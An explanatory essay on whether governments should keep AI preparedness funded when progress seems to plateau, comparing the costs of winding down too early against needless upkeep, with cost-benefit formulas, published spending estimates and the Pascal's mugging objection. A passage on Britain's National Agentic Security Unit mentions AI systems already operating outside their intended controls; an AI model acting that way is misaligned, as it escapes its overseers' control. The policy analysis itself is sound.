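# Should AI preparedness be kept up when progress seems to slow? The dispute over which error costs more

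## What is the argument for staying prepared through an AI slowdown?

AI preparedness is the staff, testing facilities, reporting channels, legal powers, security measures and research that a government keeps ready for AI systems more capable than today's. Several governments already have some of these. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California and New York have laws requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies. All of this takes money and political effort, and much of the case for it depends on the expectation that AI will keep improving. If progress seemed to stop, legislators would have a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

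Some writers on AI policy argue for staying prepared when progress seems to slow, because standing down too early could end in catastrophe, while preparing for something that never comes wastes comparatively little. Critics doubt that the danger is likely enough to deserve so much weight, or that staying ready takes as few resources as the argument assumes.

### Plateaus, and why they are hard to recognise

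A plateau is a period, temporary or lasting, in which the capabilities of the best AI systems stop growing or grow much more slowly. Governments already plan for the possibility. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, sets out four scenarios in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), and progress stalls or slows in two of them. In the stalled scenario, as The Northlines summarises it, the most advanced systems stay roughly as they are while businesses keep finding uses for them. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes a trajectory of slower progress.

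Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, gives two possible causes of a plateau. The first is that each further gain in capability requires more spending on computing power, and investors may cut back if AI products do not earn enough. The second is that large language models, which make up most of today's systems, may turn out to be unsuited to important tasks, such as those that need more independent action. Researchers would then have to move to a different approach, with few visible breakthroughs in the meantime. Leicht expects either kind of plateau to pass, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep getting better, which should eventually make the field attractive to investors again.

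This is a judgement about likelihood, and the history of other technologies only partly supports it. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2024), critics regularly declared Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) dead just before a manufacturing breakthrough revived it. The column also cites aviation, where progress was very slow until jets replaced propellers in the late 1950s. But aircraft then seemed to plateau again, and such plateaus can last a long time.

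People living through a plateau also can't easily tell which sort they are in, or whether they are in one at all. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126.2 on it at its release in March 2023. The model that overtook it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out in February 2024 and scored 126.5. Anyone plotting such an index at the time would have seen the frontier stand still for almost a year, even though GPT-4's rivals were catching up from well below. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year. The Taipei Times column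 welcomed a break in the hype about AI in November 2024, but the index's frontier rose by six points between that September and that December.

It is also hard to measure whether progress has slowed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a much-cited measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A model family that improved at a constant rate could therefore seem to surge and then slow down. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that knowing whether AI is "hitting the wall" would require a scale on which each step represents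 the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists.

Progress can also seem to slow because tests run out of hard questions. A model that has reached the top of its test looks much the same on a chart as one that has stopped improving. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for one Anthropic model. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

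As of December 2026, AI progress has not stalled. Measurements from several sources agree on this, though they disagree about the pace:

- Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability. Three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the fourth went on rising at its old rate.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figures: scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when METR counts models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
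- Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's updated time horizons. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, the exponential trend continues on tasks that a computer can check, while models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

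Sceptics dispute how much these trends mean outside the laboratory. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of task their models manage in real research work. These tasks are far shorter than the benchmark trends would suggest. OpenAI's figure still grew between June and October, but much more slowly than forecasters had projected. The dispute over preparedness is about slowdowns that may come later, or may only seem to have happened.

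### Two ways to be wrong

A government that believes it sees a plateau has to decide what to do before it knows how the plateau will end. Simplified to two choices and two outcomes, its position looks like this:

| | Progress resumes | Progress does not resume |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness kept | Staff, tests and legal powers are in place when more capable systems arrive | **Needless upkeep**: the government goes on paying to guard against systems that never arrive |
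| Preparedness dropped | **Premature wind-down**: more capable systems arrive and the government has to rebuild in a hurry | The government saves the cost of upkeep and loses little by it |

The table leaves out partial measures. A government might halve a testing budget, or let a reporting rule lapse and keep the experts who used to read the reports. But the table still shows that people can think progress has probably ended for good and favour staying prepared anyway, provided that winding down too early would be a much worse mistake than staying prepared unnecessarily.

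### The argument step by step

Leicht's article explains how a plateau would affect politics. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argues for starting early and spending freely. It is mainly about what governments should do while AI is advancing, so applying its argument to a plateau requires some inference.

The argument starts from the premise that transformative AI is a real possibility. Winter and Bullock define this as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and they assume, without defending it, that there is a real possibility of this within ten years. In a shorter restatement, Bullock (2026) says that a reader who sees even a small chance of the predictions coming true should find the case "overwhelmingly strong". A plateau would presumably lower the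 probability of transformative AI, though by how much depends on its cause. The essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* takes seriously the idea that language models will level off, but still holds that nobody can be very confident that transformative AI is more than 10 or 20 years away.

The argument also rests on uncertainty about what such systems could do and how best to respond to them. Winter and Bullock think governments have a terrible record of predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, a law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They conclude that governments should avoid detailed rules for now and work on being able to write good ones later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They also assume that some government oversight is eventually inevitable, because a technology this powerful would have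 military uses.

The argument rests mainly on how long preparation takes. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and drafting legal powers that are flexible and lawful all take years. On this view, a government that waits until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government may well overreact, with harsh or incompetent rules that hurt companies without protecting anyone. They therefore think AI companies also have an interest in a competent regulator.

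Leicht explains why preparedness would be at risk in a plateau. With few striking advances or new harms in the news, politicians would lose interest in regulation, while companies might press them to remove safeguards in the hope of restarting progress. He also describes a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Advocates of strict rules have often made strong claims about fast-growing dangers. A plateau would seem to prove them wrong, and policymakers might then distrust both their old proposals and any new ones. Leicht argues from political incentives and cites no government that has behaved this way. Even if he is right that governments are likely to wind down preparedness during a plateau, that does not show they would be wrong to do so.

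Leicht's argument also needs the premise that the period after a plateau could be unusually dangerous. Computing power and users may accumulate during the plateau (an overhang), so that progress and its effects come faster when progress resumes. The new systems may also use a different technical approach with different dangers, and safety methods developed for the old approach may not work on them. Leicht therefore wants governments to invest in expertise, access and tools for following the field, which he expects to serve them better than any fixed framework written today. He also advises advocates to hedge their forecasts and say openly that progress may plateau, so that a slowdown damages their credibility less.

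The last premise is that staying prepared costs little compared with what is at stake. Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies, so nearly all the cost would fall on taxpayers, and they set almost no limit on the money or political effort a government should spend. Even if there were a 95% chance that the money spent on a given measure was wasted, they write, the remaining 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost a thousand times over in expectation. For that to be true, the benefit would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $2 trillion for a $100 million programme. Winter and Bullock do not estimate the benefit of any particular measure. They rely on the general scale of what they call the most important invention in human history.

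They do concede that most of their measures would be redundant if progress levels off "and it becomes clear that transformative systems are not on the horizon". Both conditions have to hold. A government would notice the levelling-off first, and it might be years before the second condition was met, if it ever was. Until then, their reasoning still favours staying prepared, and they do not say what evidence should lead a government to stop.

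### What governments would be keeping

The claim that staying prepared costs little applies to capacity measures, which build knowledge and add staff without restricting developers much, but not to restrictive measures, which limit what developers may build or release.

Winter and Bullock mostly recommend building capacity. They want more money and a wider mandate for CAISI, whose British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much funding. They also want protection for employees who report serious dangers, voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of models, and perhaps a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency. They favour reporting requirements too. The Biden administration proposed a federal rule, which the government later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months.

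Winter and Bullock discuss several restrictive measures that they oppose at present. These include a law against AI research, an international treaty against frontier development, a moratorium on building data centres, and a licensing system like the one for new medicines, under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. Anyone who wants to keep a licensing system running through a plateau therefore cannot rely on Winter and Bullock's estimate of the costs.

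Some measures fall in between. Independent audits demand more of companies than reports do, though Winter and Bullock consider the burden fairly small. They also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. Such a rule places little burden on developers before then but may restrict them a good deal afterward. Winter and Bullock leave out wider emergency powers because they fear that governments would abuse them.

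This argument resembles the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The strong form of the principle forbids any action that might endanger public health or safety until whoever proposes it proves it safe. The cost-benefit form, which the European Union endorses, requires regulators to weigh the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. Winter and Bullock reject the strong form because it ignores the harm that regulation can do, but think the cost-benefit form may well be compatible with their own approach. The argument for staying prepared depends only on the cost-benefit form. Someone who accepted the strong form would want restrictive measures whether or not progress had slowed.

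Critics make three main objections. They say the argument is Pascalian because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous disaster outweigh every ordinary downside. They say needless upkeep can do lasting damage too, by preventing innovation and by leading to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated firms instead of the public. And they say a government can safely let its preparedness lapse during a plateau because it can rebuild once progress has visibly resumed.

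## How can the costs of the two errors be compared?

Critics who raise these three objections are disputing different quantities, so it helps to write the quantities down. Suppose a government reviews its preparedness once a year during a plateau. As a rough test, it should keep that preparedness for another year if

q × e × (1 − s) × L > C + K

where

- q is the chance that dangerous progress resumes during the year;
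- L is the loss to expect if progress resumes and the government has not prepared;
- e is the share of that loss that standing preparedness would avert;
- s is the share of that benefit the government could still get by winding down now and rebuilding once progress has visibly resumed;
- C is the yearly running cost;
- K is the expected cost of harms from preparedness that nobody can undo later, such as regulatory capture or inventions that never happen.

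The left side is the expected cost of winding down too early, and the right side is the cost of staying prepared. C isn't multiplied by a probability because the government pays it whether or not progress resumes. L is an average because progress could resume without any disaster. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 trillion counts as a loss of $10 trillion.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that q is 5%, e is 2%, L is $10 trillion, C is $2 billion, and s and K are zero. The benefit of staying prepared is then 5% × 2% × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year, against a cost of $2 billion. That five-to-one return is still good, though far below the thousandfold return that Winter and Bullock have in mind.

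In this example, winding down too early costs $200 billion (2% of $10 trillion) in the year that progress resumes. That is a hundred times the cost of a year's upkeep, so staying prepared is worthwhile as long as q, the yearly chance that progress resumes, is above 1%. Winter and Bullock do not say when a government should stop, but in this example it should wind down once it estimates that q is below 1%.

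Under the same assumptions, such a policy would be hard to defend in public. If progress has a 5% chance of resuming each year, there is a 60% chance that it stays stopped for ten years. The government would then have spent $20 billion guarding against something that did not happen, even though the decision was right given the evidence it had.

Changing any one of three values reverses the verdict:

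| Change to the example | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Verdict | Value at which the two sides are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $2 billion | Keep | – |
| e = 0.2% instead of 2% | $1 billion | $2 billion | Wind down | e = 0.4% |
| s = 90% instead of zero | $1 billion | $2 billion | Wind down | s = 80% |
| K = $10 billion instead of zero | $10 billion | $12 billion | Wind down | K = $8 billion |

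A low e corresponds to the Pascalian objection, a high K to the objection about lasting damage, and a high s to the objection about rebuilding. The Pascalian objection is especially hard to settle, because it is unclear how anyone could tell an e of 2% from one of 0.2% for an institution that has never faced the event it was set up to handle.

Staying prepared could stop being worthwhile even if critics are only partly right on each of these points. Suppose e is 1%, s is 50% and K is $1 billion. Any one of these changes alone leaves staying prepared clearly worthwhile, but together they cut the benefit to $2.5 billion and raise the cost to $3 billion.

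Defenders of preparedness can reply by raising L. If the loss is $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, staying prepared passes the test in every row of the table. This matters if the larger figure is right, but it also means that anyone free to choose L can get almost any result they like. Much of the unease about Pascalian reasoning comes from this freedom.

### What the test leaves out

The test treats q and s as separate, although they depend on each other. An overhang of computing power makes progress more likely to resume, and more likely to be fast when it does. A fast resumption leaves less time to rebuild and probably does more damage. Using average values hides this link between damage and time to rebuild. Suppose that half of possible resumptions are slow, with a loss of $4 trillion and an s of 90%, and the other half are fast, with a loss of $16 trillion and an s of 10%. The averages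 are $10 trillion and 50%, which give a benefit of $5 billion. Calculating the two cases separately gives $7.4 billion, because the largest losses come when rebuilding works worst. Someone who is confident that a government could usually rebuild in time may therefore still underestimate what the government loses by winding down its preparedness.

Preparedness is also useful during a plateau, because people would keep using existing models and finding new ways to misuse them. In October 2026 the British government announced a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the unit will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Such systems already exist, so the case for the unit doesn't depend on q. In the worked example, if protection against existing models justified three quarters of the $2 billion, future models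 would have to justify only the remaining $500 million. Staying prepared would then pass the test even with an e of 0.2%, or with an s of 90%.

A third difficulty is that measures differ in C and K. Both are probably small for a reporting rule, while the K of a licensing system could be very large. If measures are judged as a package, a bad one can pass because of a good one. For example, a testing institute might bring $9 billion of benefit for $1 billion, while a licensing system brings $1 billion of benefit for $1 billion in running costs and $3 billion in lasting harm. The package would pass, with $10 billion of benefit against $5 billion of cost, but the government would do better to keep only the institute.

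The first few million dollars spent on testing probably prevent more harm than the last few million, so a government should ask whether the next increase or cut is worthwhile, as well as whether to have an institute at all.

### How much spending could be justified?

Economists and philosophers have estimated how much governments should pay to avoid catastrophes. None of the estimates below is based on a plateau in AI progress, but they show what values people use in such calculations and how much the results depend on those values.

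Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the ordinary cost-benefit methods of American agencies to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They want to show that a government can justify much more spending without giving any weight to future generations. Their calculation for the United States goes as follows:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
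2. They assume that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion would cut the risk of such a catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation uses. These figures come from what people accept in practice, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. The total is $1.27 trillion.
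4. They suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions deliberately cautious. They think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the ratio exceeds 20.

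The argument depends mostly on the second step. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. They don't derive the 0.1 points from evidence about particular measures. They put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. To cut the risk by 0.1 points, the measures would have to remove about a twentieth of it. That may well be achievable, but this is a judgement that a sceptic about e would not share.

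It is also hard to extract a figure for AI alone. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates, but for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of that total would go to biological defences. On their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. Their estimate of the danger assumes that AI keeps advancing quickly. A plateau would lower the danger, which could make even this small reduction harder to achieve.

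Their calculation also leaves out the last two objections. It compares the measures with doing nothing rather than with taking them later, so s is zero, and it counts only the money spent, so K is zero. In the cautious version, even a moderate value for either could push the benefit below the cost. If later action could recover 40% of the benefit, $646 billion would shrink to $388 billion, just under the cost.

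Shulman and Thornley's further argument, about pandemics, avoids most of these difficulties. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that estimate, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics of that size happen about once a century, so the argument doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. There is no comparable record for AI disasters, but the Covid figure suggests that the $10 trillion loss in the worked example is not unreasonably large.

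Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income would be worth spending on AI risk alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP ($85,000). Spreading that amount over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives would mean spending between 5% and 10% of income every year. Jones then adjusts this figure for how much of the risk the money can remove.

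In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. After spending x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the largest fraction of it that spending could remove, and α governs how quickly spending removes that fraction. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%.

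Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Raising the upper limit on the risk to 10% increased the average to 20.7%, while giving some weight to future generations instead increased it to 18.4%.

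The runs with no spending matter most for a plateau. In Jones's model, spending is not worthwhile at all when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, as a multiple of a year's GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best policy would be to spend nothing. The same would happen if the money were five times less effective. A government that became convinced that a plateau had cut the risk over the coming decade tenfold could therefore use Jones's own model to argue for standing down.

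There is a good reason not to apply that result to a small institute, though. Fewer than 2% of the simulations gave a best share above zero but below 1% of GDP, so the best share was nearly always either zero or at least 1%. This is partly because the equation treats the first dollar as only slightly more effective than later ones. A real government would presumably begin with its most useful measures, and the first competent testing team is likely to achieve far more per dollar than the thousandth. Jones also had to assume the ranges for effectiveness, and the average of 8.1% depends heavily on them. The model does not include the option of waiting and spending later, and its only cost is the consumption people give up, so s and K are again zero.

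### What governments actually spend

Present budgets are tiny by comparison. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute is due to get another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give the period the money will cover.

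The US Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request by the administration to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, even as its parent agency's budget would fall.

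The table puts these sums beside the published estimates, taking American GDP as about $28 trillion.

| | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 appropriation | $10 million |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $28 million |
| AISI, before the new money | $89 million |
| AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley | up to $1 billion |
| Running cost in the worked example | $2 billion |
| 1% of American GDP, which Jones finds worthwhile in 65% of simulations | $280 billion |
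| Best spending in Jones's baseline case | $4.4 trillion |

Jones's estimates cover all of society's spending on reducing AI risk, including by companies and charities, whereas each budget covers a single agency. The budgets also understate the resources the agencies use. For example, AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, and the computing it uses could serve other purposes.

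Even so, such adjustments are too small to close the gap. By Shulman and Thornley's method, which counts only a country's own citizens, the same reduction in global risk is worth more to a country with more people. Yet Britain, with about a fifth of America's population, spends roughly nine times as much on its institute. Either Britain is spending too much or the United States too little, unless the two institutes differ greatly in what they achieve for the money.

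The running cost of agencies this size is unlikely to determine whether they are worth keeping through a plateau. In the worked example, progress has a 5% chance of resuming and the loss is $10 trillion. Even if rebuilding later could recover 90% of the benefit, a $10 million agency would be worth keeping if it averted 0.02% of the loss. It might not, since a small agency presumably averts less than the $2 billion programme in the example. But a critic who wants to close it would do better to argue about K than about the budget. If keeping the agency open for another year did lasting harm worth $100 million in expectation, that harm would be ten times the running cost.

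## Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

The Pascalian objection is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that people should bet on God's existence. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson restate his wager in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If God exists, believers gain something infinitely good. If not, they lose something finite, such as the hours they spent in church. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so believing has the higher expected value however unlikely God is. The best-known reply is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the very belief Pascal recommends.

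Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that the problem doesn't depend on infinity. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers: 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion layers, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. Nobody would believe the threat, but its probability doesn't fall as fast as the number of lives grows, because adding another arrow barely makes the story more complicated. Yudkowsky thought it absurd to pay, but could not say which step of the calculation was wrong.

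*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magic powers. When asked, Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

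Anyone who reasons like this can be exploited by someone who promises a large enough payoff. Hájek and Jackson add that the problem arises without a mugger. Any passer-by has some minute chance of having the same powers, so Pascal should apparently give his wallet to strangers.

### The objection to AI policy

In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger gets the wallet by citing research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, brings the charge of Pascal's mugging against AI regulation in *Rules for Robots*. Broughel complains that people use existential risk to shut down debate, arguing that "any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the most remote chance" of humanity's end. A government that accepted this, Broughel argues, could go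 bankrupt "chasing phantom risks".

In such cases, Broughel would set the cost-benefit calculation aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. Broughel expects most muggings to fail this test, and accepts that there may be good reasons to spend a lot when a case passes. On this view, strict oversight makes sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. Broughel's example is software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

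Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a similar complaint using a formula from risk analysis, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure could be every human life until the sun burns out, but the hazard is specified only as "AI", a term Benthall considers too imprecise for the purpose.

Broughel's first demand would be hard to meet during a plateau, because the dangerous systems would not exist yet. The second is easier to meet, at least in part. A testing institute can show that it finds dangerous abilities in existing models, and a government can run drills. Both would give a reason to think that e, the share of the loss that preparedness averts, is more than a made-up number, though neither would prove that the institute could cope with a new kind of system.

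### Why a high chance of disaster is not enough

Defenders of AI safety work usually reply that the danger isn't remote. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety commonly put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, 20% or 50%. Its own rough figure is 1%, which is still an ordinary probability, about the chance that a given person has red hair.

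In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Shulman's co-author on the cost-benefit estimate, argued that this reply relies on the wrong probability. What matters is the difference-making probability, the chance that your payment averts a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is almost no chance that he can do it, but he points out that hell is not a remote possibility, since its probability is 50%. That is true, but it gives you no reason to pay, because 50% is not the probability that your payment would change the outcome.

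Thornley was mainly thinking of individuals who wonder whether to work on AI safety. He believes their chances of making a difference are good enough, because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. The usual reply works better for decisions by governments, because if the danger is high, the United States government could plausibly do something substantial about it. But a legislature deciding whether to keep a testing institute needs to know what the institute itself adds, rather than what the whole government could do, and it can't work that out from a high chance of disaster alone.

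Thornley's point is more pressing during a plateau. The survey recorded researchers' views during rapid progress, and its figures would presumably fall if progress stopped. Preparedness would then make a difference only if progress resumed, it would otherwise lead to disaster, and the preparedness programme could prevent that disaster.

### How unlikely is too unlikely?

The chance that an action makes the difference can be small without being Pascalian. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, points out that societies routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and consider it prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still train pilots to handle engine failures, though any single training session or briefing presumably lowers the risk by much less than one in a million.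 Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century.

Lewis therefore proposes a cautious threshold, that nobody should call it a mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher. He doesn't claim that everything below the threshold is a mugging, or that everything above it is worth doing. If airlines spend too much on safety, for example, it is because the costs exceed the benefits, which ordinary arithmetic can show.

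The aviation example is a weaker guide to AI than it looks. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a precaution that helps once in a million flights will probably save an aircraft before long, and accident records show whether it does. An AI catastrophe might happen once or never. Asteroid defence is a closer match because it too may never prevent a disaster, but astronomers can count asteroids, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

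Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, collects other proposals for how small a probability must be before it can be ignored, and they differ widely. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of around one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about one in 2 quadrillion. The chance that Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise is below all three. Thorstad also quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. A 1 in 100,000 chance is ten times Borel's threshold but only just meets Condorcet's.

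Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. Hájek and Jackson report an argument by the philosopher Petra Kosonen that people who do so will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. The alternative is what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. Many people find this absurd too. But according to another result that Hájek and Jackson describe, anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be implausibly averse to risk or have circular preferences.

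Whether a chance meets any threshold also depends on how one divides up the decision. Crossing one road without looking is very unlikely to kill you, but never looking is dangerous. A government could abolish a testing institute one employee at a time by arguing that no single employee is likely to prevent a catastrophe. Lewis allows for this by asking whether the chance reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the decision. For preparedness, the reasonable unit is probably a whole programme over several years.

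### What a preparedness programme could change

In the earlier worked example, progress has a 5% chance of resuming each year, and the expected loss of $10 trillion could stand for a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 trillion. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.5%. If preparedness has a 2% chance of averting it, the chance that preparedness makes the difference is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,250 over ten years. If the yearly chance were divided evenly among a thousand staff, each person's share would be only 1 in 10 million. A government is therefore much further from a Pascal's mugging than any one of its staff.

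This depends on the programme working. If the mugger has no powers, giving him a billion wallets achieves no more than giving him one. Suppose a testing institute averts a catastrophe only if four conditions hold: its tests reveal the danger, someone has the legal power to respond, that person acts in time, and the developer would not have fixed the problem anyway. The table shows how the result changes with the probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold.

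| Chance at each step | e | Yearly chance of averting a catastrophe | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1 in 3,200 | $31 billion |
| 20% | 0.16% | 1 in 125,000 | $800 million |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 1 in 32 million | $3 million |

The middle row reflects a fairly pessimistic view of government. The chance is still eight times Lewis's one in a million, so this is not a Pascal's mugging, but a programme costing $2 billion a year would waste money. An agency costing $89 million, like Britain's AI Security Institute, would be worth keeping if it had the same chance. In the bottom row, even CAISI's $10 million would be too much, and we don't need a special rule about tiny probabilities to reach that conclusion.

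A rule of ignoring very small probabilities would change the decision only in a narrow range. With $100 trillion at stake, a $10 million agency pays for itself if it has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of averting the catastrophe. Someone who ignored any chance below 1 in a million would close the agency if its chance lay between those two figures. The chance over ten years is about eight times as large, which eliminates most of that range.

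Defenders of unlikely claims often answer objections by saying that even a 1% chance would be enough. Thorstad warns against this habit, which would push preparedness towards the bottom row. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, for example, holds that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad replies that the overall probability shrinks quickly when this move is repeated. Someone who says "even 1%" about the end of the plateau, then about a catastrophe following, and then about the programme averting it is left with a chance of one in a million. Yetter-Chappell answers that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that a sceptic can't treat his own starting point as the default.

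Winter and Bullock's claim that a 5% chance of success offers a thousandfold return can be checked in the same way. A 5% chance is too high for a Pascal's mugging. But what they count as success may fall far short of averting a catastrophe, and the calculation depends on how far short it falls.

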